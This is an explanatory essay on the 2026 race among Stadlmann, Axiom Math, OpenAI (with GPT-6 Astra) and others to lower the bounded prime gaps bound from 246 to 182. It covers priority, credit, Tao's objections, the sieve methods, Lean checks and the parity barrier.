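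OpenAI did have such a result by then, according to Weijie Su, a University of Pennsylvania statistician who also works for the company. Su gave his account on 8 September in an interview with 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*. On 15 August he tried the problem on an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. He says the model first improved 246 to 240 and then got to 188 fairly quickly, and that the last step, from 188 to 186, took the most work.

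OpenAI's paper on the bound of 186 is dated 30 August, and Stadlmann posted hers on 31 August. The other announcements came on 3 September. According to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), an excitable report but useful for the order of events, Axiom Math announced 212 in the morning and OpenAI announced 186 a few hours later. Axiom is a start-up that develops AI for proving theorems. Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, told its team that their claim to the world record might no longer be accurate, because OpenAI had just put a proof of 186 on GitHub.

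Su says that Anthropic announced 188 right after Axiom's announcement, but not whether this was before or after OpenAI's. (Some press figures for that day are wrong. One Chinese report gives 260 for Anthropic's model, which would not even have improved on 246.)

OpenAI published its result together with the model, as the rumour had suggested it might. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the bound of 186 as one of two new results on prime gaps. By the next day, someone outside the company had used the model to lower the bound further. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript dated 4 September, names GPT-6 Astra as its author, "prompted by Romyar Sharifi".

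### Who was first?

The answer depends on whether one asks who found a bound, who wrote it up or who made it public.

| Bound | Found | Written up | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240, Stadlmann | months before she posted it, according to a press report | by 31 August | 31 August |
| 240, OpenAI | 15 August or soon after, according to Su | no separate paper | mentioned by Su on 8 September |
| 186, OpenAI | second half of August, according to Su | 30 August, the date on the paper | 3 September |
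| 212, Axiom Math | after Stadlmann's paper appeared | by 3 September | 3 September |

Stadlmann was the first to publish a bound below 246. She probably also found 240 before OpenAI did, although this depends on a second-hand report that she had a preliminary proof months earlier. Kowal says only that she succeeded in the summer of 2026, which could mean June or August. According to Su, OpenAI had a bound of 186 and a finished paper before Stadlmann posted 240.

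The rumour gives Su's account some support, because theHigherGeometer reported it a week after the date Su says he began. The rumour was also of a significant improvement, which fits 188 better than 240. But it doesn't confirm any particular number, and Su's dates for the individual steps are his own recollection.

OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, but it mentions Stadlmann's proof of 240, which she posted a day later, and lists her paper as "forthcoming". Either OpenAI had heard about her result before it was public, or someone added the reference later without changing the date. The word "forthcoming" fits the first explanation better. If that is right, and if Stadlmann had also heard about OpenAI's work, each knew about the other's work before either published.

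### Did the rumour affect when Stadlmann published?

Stadlmann's introduction doesn't mention OpenAI or a rumour. Her remark about limited time could mean that she released the paper in a hurry, or equally that a long project had used up the available computing time.

Two press reports give a more specific reason. In *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 梦晨 (2026) says that Stadlmann was still working on a stronger result when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem. She then posted the version she had, explaining that she could not compete with a company's computing power. 梦晨 takes this account from Wikipedia. Kowal writes that Stadlmann published at the end of August partly because of news about OpenAI's work, but gives no source.

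Another reader, theHigherGeometer, guessed on 3 September that the improvement was so small because the novelty was in the technique, and "perhaps" because the rumour had made the timing urgent.

The paper shows some signs of haste. In the first version, the main theorem defines H_1 and then states the bound for H_m. The conflicting degrees for the polynomials and the missing code also suggest haste, but this is weak evidence because such slips are common in first versions.

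Together, the reports make it likely that news of OpenAI's result affected when Stadlmann published. The reports are also consistent with the paper's unused general parts, which look like preparation for a bound below 240. If she heard the news at about the time of the Mathstodon post, she had nine days before she published. The matrices took days to compute, so she could have tested only a few more regions in that time.

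### Credit for the ideas

Stadlmann's work contributed to both main results of 3 September. Axiom's bound of 212 builds on her new paper, and OpenAI's bound of 186 uses her 2025 paper.

OpenAI cites both papers. It takes an estimate for primes in arithmetic progressions from the 2025 paper and adapts it to a wider class of moduli. It also uses that paper's prime minorant, which keeps all but at most 0.002 percent of the primes' total. OpenAI cites the new paper only for the bound of 240, which it calls "independent concurrent work".

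The bound of 186 probably did not come from the method Stadlmann had just published, as some readers assumed. The rumour was circulating nine days before her paper appeared, and the two proofs use different conditions to make sure that the moduli factor conveniently. OpenAI's proof still relies heavily on Stadlmann's older estimates, which had been available for years.

On the launch page, OpenAI credits Stadlmann in a footnote with having "recently improved that bound to 240" before giving its own result of 186. By Su's account, the 186 result was finished before hers, though someone who read only the footnote would probably think it was a response to her paper.

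Accounts differ on how to divide credit between the model and the people who used it. The 186 paper lists OpenAI as its author, and its abstract ends with "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra." The launch page has the more cautious wording that the model "helped establish" the bound. Su's account is closer to the abstract. He told 韩 that he gave the model only simple prompts, that a substantial advance on this problem was beyond his expertise, and that the new idea came from the model. He and his colleagues then worked on a computer-checked version of the main argument. He also said that number theorists should have the final word on the technical details.

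### Objections to the race

When theHigherGeometer reported the rumour, they complained about delaying a scientific result for commercial reasons. They wrote that a journal embargo would have been an acceptable reason to wait, but that mathematicians rarely publish in journals with embargoes.

The known dates support part of this complaint. OpenAI announced the result with its new model, but it also spent part of the second half of August improving the bound, checking the proof and writing the paper. If the paper was complete on 30 August, OpenAI waited four days to release it. The company could have announced 240 or 188 earlier. In the interview, Su discusses the order of events and the importance of the result, but he doesn't explain why the company didn't announce sooner or address the charge that it timed the release for publicity.

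Terence Tao, who had organised the Polymath project, objected to the race itself, calling it an "unedifying spectacle" in a post that theHigherGeometer linked to on 3 September. Tao had mentioned three companies, and theHigherGeometer could not identify the third. It was probably Anthropic, judging from Su's account.

Tao explained his reasons more fully in later posts, which 梦晨 summarises. He saw an early form of the problem in 2013, when mathematicians rushing to improve Zhang's bound explained and checked their arguments less carefully. He proposed the Polymath project that June to turn the competition into a collaboration.

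He then imagined what would have happened if today's AI companies had existed in 2005. In his scenario, they spend millions of dollars on computing within a month of the paper by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım and bring the bound down to the low hundreds. Then they move on, leaving hundreds of pages that almost nobody is willing or able to work through. Around 2010, a mathematician extracts something like Maynard's sieve from them but keeps it secret, because publishing any new idea would start another race. The mathematician later gives up without publishing. By 2013, Maynard has moved to other research, and Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop.

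In Tao's story, the race for a smaller bound removes the incentive to develop Maynard's sieve, which number theorists now use on many other problems and teach in advanced courses. He criticizes companies that choose to pursue only the bound, without working with specialists, writing papers for peer review or trying to improve human understanding. He does not regard that loss of incentive as an inevitable effect of AI, and he suggested that the companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions.

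The events of 2026 match Tao's story only in part. Axiom and OpenAI both released papers with their arguments, and Axiom's is an example of a competitor developing a published idea and crediting its source. But Tao's point about incentives still applies. If the reports about Stadlmann's timing are correct, she published before she had taken her method as far as she wanted because she might be overtaken. The race would then have caused haste rather than the secrecy Tao imagined, but both interrupt the work of the person who had the idea.

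Tao called Stadlmann's paper an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath's original arguments, and noted that she worked alone, using traditional numerical methods. According to 梦晨, she spent two years on it and used no AI for the mathematics, the code or the writing. Maynard, her former supervisor, said computation was one of her strengths and was crucial to this result.

Others were more enthusiastic about the race. 新智元 reports that the number theorist Ken Ono called 3 September the craziest day in the history of his subject, and that the Axiom team said the time between a human dream and a proof could shrink from a lifetime to a few hours.

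Su was also excited on the day, but he was more reserved in the interview. He said that 186 was not a major mathematical breakthrough and that others would soon improve it. He thought Zhang's theorem mattered far more than the number 70,000,000, because before it nobody could prove that any fixed bound existed. Tao similarly thinks that a record is not a measure of progress. Su still considers the proof of 186 a real technical advance, because it uses the factorisation of the moduli more fully than earlier proofs did.

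## How did others go below 240, and how far can the method go?

By 4 September 2026, four days after Stadlmann posted her paper, there were written proofs of bounds of 236, 212, 186 and 182. They all follow her plan but use tuples of fewer than 49 members.

Two papers reach a bound of 236. MathWorld lists one by Shiva Kintali, dated 1 September. Kintali directed several AI systems, took the estimates for primes from earlier papers, and checked the finite calculations with exact arithmetic. Song and Yue (2026) submitted the other, *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, to a cryptology preprint server three days later. GPT-6 Astra produced the proof of the 182 bound, which Sharifi (2026) presents in *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182*.

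There is less evidence for the bound of 188. Su told 韩 that Anthropic had announced it, but it appears in neither MathWorld's table of 7 September nor Lewulis's October list of preprints.

| Bound | k | Date | Source | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 48 | 1 September | Kintali | Earlier estimates, new exact calculations |
| 236 | 48 | 4 September | Song and Yue | A second proof of the same bound |
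| 212 | 45 | 3 September | Charton and colleagues | A better region of Stadlmann's type |
| 188 | 41 | 3 September | Anthropic, according to Su | Announcement only |
| 186 | 40 | 30 August | OpenAI | Weights that depend on individual prime factors |
| 182 | 39 | 4 September | Sharifi | New estimates for primes in arithmetic progressions |

Lewulis lists nothing below 186, so 182 may still be the record in December 2026.

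The value of k is a better measure of progress than the bound, because the widths of the narrowest tuples rise unevenly:

| k | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H(k) | 182 | 186 | 188 | 196 | 200 | 210 | 212 | 216 | 226 | 236 | 240 |

Su found the step from 188 to 186 harder than everything before it. On the plain simplex, removing one member from a 41-tuple lowers the upper limit on the ratio by about 0.023, almost exactly as much as removing one from a 42-tuple, but it lowers the bound by only 2 instead of 8. The easier improvements had probably also run out by then.

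### 212: a better region of the same kind

Charton and colleagues kept Stadlmann's type of region, her five estimates and her way of building divisors from large factors and small primes. They write that the analytic ideas are hers. They searched for better parameters on a computing cluster and used the estimates more fully.

A rough calculation shows how far the region had to grow. Polymath's ratio for 50 members was 4.0043, and removing five members lowers it by about 0.1, to 3.90. In a single-layer region, the ratio must exceed 1/A_1, so A_1 must be at least about 0.256, compared with Stadlmann's 0.253. The moduli then go up to about x^0.513 instead of x^0.506, and any losses from the caps raise the required A_1 further.

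Raising A_1 to 0.2565 relies mainly on Stadlmann's own Type II estimate and requires a smaller δ. In the simplified form she used, δ can be at most 0.0375 − 3ω, where ω = A_1 − 1/4, so the limit falls from 0.0285 to 0.018. With a smaller δ, more coordinates count as large, so the caps exclude more of the region unless one can raise them.

Charton and colleagues therefore worked out more precisely which large factors the estimates can handle. They kept the exact intervals for the three divisors r, u and d_1 in the Type II estimate instead of replacing them with a simpler condition that covers every case. They also checked the factorisations over the whole range of large factors and modulus sizes, whereas checking only the worst case can reject moduli that cause no difficulty.

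For example, Stadlmann's Type II estimate sorts the large factors of a modulus mainly into two boxes, whose sizes depend on γ, the log-size of the shorter factor in the convolution. With her published parameters, the boxes for the largest moduli have these sizes:

| γ | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3200 | 0.0940 |
| 0.4227 | 0.3427 | 0.0713 |
| Smaller size of each | 0.3200 | 0.0713 |

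Suppose a modulus has four large factors of log-size 0.081 and one of 0.07. With the sizes in the last row, only the 0.07 factor fits in the second box. The other four add up to 0.324, which is too much for the first box.

But no single γ has both of those sizes. For γ up to 0.413, one of the 0.081 factors fits in the second box, and the remaining factors add up to 0.313. For larger γ, we can put the 0.07 factor in the second box instead. The four 0.081 factors then add up to 0.324, and the first box has room for at least 0.333. The modulus is therefore acceptable for every γ, and a region that allows it can have higher caps.

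### 186: weights that depend on individual primes

In Stadlmann's region, the function F depends only on the sizes of the divisors, so it does not take into account that 2,310 = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 while 2,311 is prime.

OpenAI removed this restriction by letting the weights depend on the log-sizes of the individual prime factors of each divisor. A region can then include a number like 2,310 and exclude 2,311. The integrals become more complicated, because each coordinate is now a list of log-sizes. Sharifi uses the same kind of weight and describes the measure for these integrals. In this measure, a prime factor of log-size u contributes du/u, and the very small prime factors together contribute a term involving the Dickman function, which gives the proportion of numbers without large prime factors.

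The condition on the moduli is also different. OpenAI requires them to be *triply densely divisible*. A modulus Q is triply densely divisible, for a given δ, if for every target size it has a factorisation Q = u · v in which v is within a factor of x^δ of the target and both u and v are themselves densely divisible. (The full definition also requires factorisations in which one of the two is doubly densely divisible and the other is unrestricted.)

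Factorisations of this kind supply the divisors r, d_1 and u in the proof of Stadlmann's 2025 estimate. Her theorem assumed smooth moduli, and OpenAI proved that it also holds for triply densely divisible ones. The highest level available from OpenAI's estimates depends on how well the moduli factor:

| Moduli | Condition for moduli up to x^(1/2 + 2ω) | Highest level, for very small δ |
|---|---|---|
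| Singly densely divisible | 108ω + 30δ < 1 | 0.5185 |
| Doubly densely divisible | 280ω + 80δ < 3 | 0.5214 |
| Triply densely divisible | 240ω + 80δ < 3 | 0.525 |

Triple dense divisibility allows much larger prime factors than smoothness does. OpenAI uses a test by Sarajian and Weingartner. A squarefree modulus passes if, for each prime factor p above x^δ,

p³ ≤ x^δ · (the product of the prime factors smaller than p).

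A modulus can be triply densely divisible without being smooth. With δ = 0.001, a smooth modulus has no prime factor of log-size 0.001 or more. But a modulus of log-size 0.524 could have one prime factor of log-size 0.13, with very small primes making up the remaining 0.394. This modulus is still triply densely divisible, because three times 0.13 is 0.39, which is less than 0.001 + 0.394.

The test applies to the combined modulus, while the sieve needs a separate condition for each of the two lists of divisors behind it. OpenAI found conditions that divide the factor p³ between the lists. Let D be the product of one list and E the product of the other, and write D(p) and E(p) for the parts of D and E whose prime factors are at least p. One possible division requires

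p² · D(p) ≤ x^a and p · E(p) ≤ x^b, with a + b = 1/2 + δ.

Multiplying these inequalities gives p³ · D(p) · E(p) ≤ x^(1/2 + δ). If the modulus is larger than x^(1/2), dividing by D(p) · E(p) gives the test above.

For instance, take δ = 0.02, a = 0.30 and b = 0.22. Suppose D has one prime factor of log-size 0.10, E has one of log-size 0.11, and all their other prime factors are small. The left side has log-size 2 · 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 for the prime in D and 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22 for the prime in E. Both conditions hold, so the two lists can be combined without checking the pair further. OpenAI lets the division of p³ vary with the size of p, which leaves more freedom in choosing the region.

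This class of moduli does not contain all of Stadlmann's. A modulus with two prime factors of log-size 0.145 and a smooth factor of 0.213 is not even doubly densely divisible, but her estimates cover it. OpenAI's advantage is that its moduli can go much further beyond x^(1/2):

| Limit | Polymath, k = 50 | Stadlmann, k = 49 | OpenAI, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limit on the total | 0.26 | 0.2605 | 0.2743 |
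| Inner limit when counting primes | 0.24 | 0.2455 | 0.2499 |
| Moduli from one outer and one inner list | x^0.5 | x^0.506 | x^0.5242 |

For moduli of size x^0.5242, the triple condition limits δ to just under 0.0012. Smaller moduli allow a larger δ, so OpenAI imposes separate conditions for different ranges of moduli.

### Recovering part of a discarded square

The proof of 186 also improves Polymath's epsilon enlargement. When n + h_i is prime, let U be the full sieve sum and V its part below the inner limit. Then

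U² = 2UV − V² + (U − V)².

The moduli in the last square can be too large for any available estimate, so Polymath and Stadlmann dropped the square. They could do this because it is never negative. OpenAI recovers some of its contribution.

To do this, OpenAI takes a slightly larger inner sum, with limit 0.251 instead of 0.2499. Let C be the difference between the larger inner sum and V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with each sum running over the n for which n + h_i is prime,

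Σ (U − V)² ≥ (Σ (U − V) · C)² / Σ C².

If we can calculate the two sums on the right, we get a positive lower bound for the square. For example, if the sums are 3 and 9, the square contributes at least 1.

The product of U and the larger inner sum has moduli up to x^0.5253, slightly beyond the level of 0.525 for primes, so OpenAI uses Stadlmann's earlier minorant, which has level 0.5253, for this calculation. The minorant differs from the primes only at certain products of five primes, and an upper-bound sieve shows that these contribute little. In Stadlmann's general criterion, a minorant can make the discarded square strongly negative, but OpenAI keeps the actual primes in the main sum and uses the minorant only to find this correction.

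### 182: one member fewer

Sharifi keeps most of this structure and adds new Type II and Type III estimates, proved in two companion papers. The new Type II estimate requires, among other conditions,

5γ > 3/2 + 40ω + 16δ.

With γ = 0.4 and very small δ, this gives ω < 1/80 and a level of 0.525, the same as before. The new condition improves the level for slightly longer factors. At γ = 0.405, close to the value needed for the minorant, it allows about 0.526, compared with 0.5253 from Stadlmann's estimate.

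The margin in the final inequality is small. The proof first evaluates a function with 726 rational coefficients on a region that is easier to integrate over but slightly too large. On this region, the function exceeds the threshold by 0.000277. Removing the part outside the permitted region reduces this excess by at most 0.000211, leaving about 0.000065.

### How much came from computation?

Stadlmann believed that more resources would give a better bound by the same method, and the proof of 212 confirms this. It reduced k from 49 to 45 using her estimates and the same highest polynomial degree. The gain came from a large parameter search and more careful use of the estimates, so it required mathematical work as well as computing time.

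The reduction from 45 to 40 took more than numerical optimisation. OpenAI used new weights, conditions on pairs of lists and the recovered square, none of which were in Stadlmann's paper. The reduction also required extending her 2025 estimate to new moduli, although its level stayed at 0.525. Only the last reduction, from 40 to 39, used a substantially new estimate for primes in arithmetic progressions. The proof of 186 therefore shows that her older estimate could lower the bound much further, but it gives little indication of how far her region could lower it.

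Lewulis shows that better computation can matter far more for longer runs of primes. With only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and the epsilon enlargement, he cut the tuple needed for three primes from Stadlmann's 35,265 members to 3,438. This lowered the bound on H_2 from 396,504 to 31,140. Annanay Kapila then reduced it to 20,370, using a larger support and methods from OpenAI's proof.

There was much less to gain this way for two primes, because Polymath's polynomials were already close to the best possible functions on the plain simplex for k = 50. A large improvement therefore required a different region.

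### What has Lean checked?

A Lean proof can assume results that it does not prove, so its value depends on the list of assumptions. The formal proofs of the different bounds leave different parts to other methods:

| Bound | What the Lean proof assumes |
|---|---|
| 246 | The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |
| 212 | The estimates for primes in arithmetic progressions, other analytic results and the numerical inequality |
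| 186 | Two estimates for exponential sums and the numerical bounds |
| 182 | Numerical bounds, estimates over finite fields and one result in Fourier analysis |

Chen and colleagues produced the proof of 246 with AxiomProver, Axiom's AI system for formal proofs. They wrote a blueprint that divides the argument into short statements and records how these depend on each other. AxiomProver then wrote the Lean proofs, and the team organised them into a library that covers most of Maynard's paper and the part of Polymath's that leads to 246. They also obtain Maynard's bound of 600 from the same general argument.

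The Lean proof shows that the bound of 212 follows from estimates for primes and a numerical inequality. It assumes the estimates, which Charton and colleagues prove in their paper. A separate exact calculation verifies the inequality.

The Lean proof of 186 covers more of the number theory. It assumes two estimates for sums over finite fields, which ultimately come from Deligne's theorems. Lean checks the steps from these sums to the distribution of primes, and from there to the gap bound. A separate program verifies the integrals with rigorous error bounds.

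Any proof of a bound below 240 also proves that H_1 ≤ 240, but it does not check Stadlmann's proof. The formalisation of 212 assumes its own versions of her five estimates, and the formalisation of 186 uses estimates for densely divisible moduli. Her Lemma 6 applies to some moduli outside that class, so a formal proof of OpenAI's version would not prove the lemma.

OpenAI's paper corrects several details in Stadlmann's earlier construction of the 2025 minorant, including an ordering condition on the primes in one region and a missing Siegel–Walfisz condition. The corrections don't change the minorant itself.

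### How much further can these regions go?

The argument for the upper limit (k/(k − 1)) log k also works for larger regions. If the coordinates add up to at most T, the sieve ratio can be no larger than

T · (k/(k − 1)) · log k.

Sharifi proves the same inequality for weights that depend on individual prime factors. This maximum is 1.038 for Polymath's 50-tuples, 1.035 for Stadlmann's 49-tuples and 1.038 for OpenAI's 40-tuples. The three proofs therefore succeeded by about the same margin, and most of the reduction from 49 to 40 members comes from the larger outer limit.

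With OpenAI's outer limit of 0.2743, the maximum is below 1 for k = 34 and slightly above 1 for k = 35, so no function on such a region can give a bound below H(35) = 158. Reaching 158 would require a nearly optimal function and almost no loss from the other restrictions. If a proof needs a maximum of about 1.035, as the existing ones did, reaching k = 30 and a bound of 136 would require an outer limit of about 0.294.

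Raising the outer limit makes the moduli larger, unless one also lowers the inner limit and counts primes over less of the region. Much smaller bounds probably require either estimates for moduli well beyond x^0.525 or another way to recover what the present argument discards.

### The Elliott–Halberstam conjectures

The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would almost completely remove the restriction on moduli. *The prime tuples conjecture, sieve theory, and the work of Goldston-Pintz-Yildirim* (2013) treats the conjecture as a family of statements, one for each level θ below 1.

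With θ close to 1, the ratio on the simplex of size 1 only has to exceed 2, which Maynard achieved for k = 5. Since H(5) = 12, the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture implies H_1 ≤ 12. For k = 4, the ratio on this simplex cannot exceed 1.848, so a smaller bound requires a larger region.

The generalised conjecture makes this possible by extending the same even distribution to convolutions of two sequences, provided neither factor is too short and one satisfies the Siegel–Walfisz condition. Polymath used it to handle larger regions and prove the two-primes statement for k = 3. Since (0, 2, 6) has width 6, the conjecture implies H_1 ≤ 6. For three primes, the original conjecture gives H_2 ≤ 270 and the generalised one gives H_2 ≤ 252, according to MathWorld.

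### Why 6 is the limit

Even assuming the generalised conjecture, this kind of sieve cannot lower the bound to 4 or 2. The obstacle is *parity*. Information about divisors and remainders is not enough to determine whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. Su told 韩 that this difficulty is structural and that better numerical optimisation cannot remove it.

Polymath's argument for the limit of 6 uses the Liouville function λ(n). It is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if the number is odd. Every prime therefore has λ = −1. Now give each n the additional weight

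w(n) = (1 − λ(n)λ(n + 2)) · (1 − λ(n + 2)λ(n + 6)).

This weight is never negative. It is zero if n and n + 2 are both prime, because then λ(n)λ(n + 2) = 1, and also if n + 2 and n + 6 are both prime. It therefore removes every pair of primes in the triple that are 2 or 4 apart, but it can keep pairs that are 6 apart.

| n | n, n + 2, n + 6 | Values of λ | w(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17, 19, 23 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
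| 23 | 23, 25, 29 | −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| 35 | 35, 37, 41 | 1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 47 | 47, 49, 53 | −1, 1, −1 | 4 |

Multiplying out the weight gives

w(n) = 1 − λ(n)λ(n + 2) − λ(n + 2)λ(n + 6) + λ(n)λ(n + 6).

Number theorists expect each product of two λ values to average to zero, even among numbers with a given remainder, so w(n) should average 1. Over the fifteen values n = 5, 11, 17, …, 89, its average is 16/15.

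The same cancellation should occur when counting only those n for which a particular member of the triple is prime, so the sieve would obtain essentially the same averages with or without the extra weight. If those averages were enough to prove that pairs of primes 2 or 4 apart must occur, they would also prove it with the extra weight, which removes all such pairs.

A similar weight cannot remove all three pairs from the triple. That would require λ(n), λ(n + 2) and λ(n + 6) all to differ, but λ has only two possible values. This is why the obstacle allows a bound of 6. To go lower, a proof needs information that distinguishes numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number.
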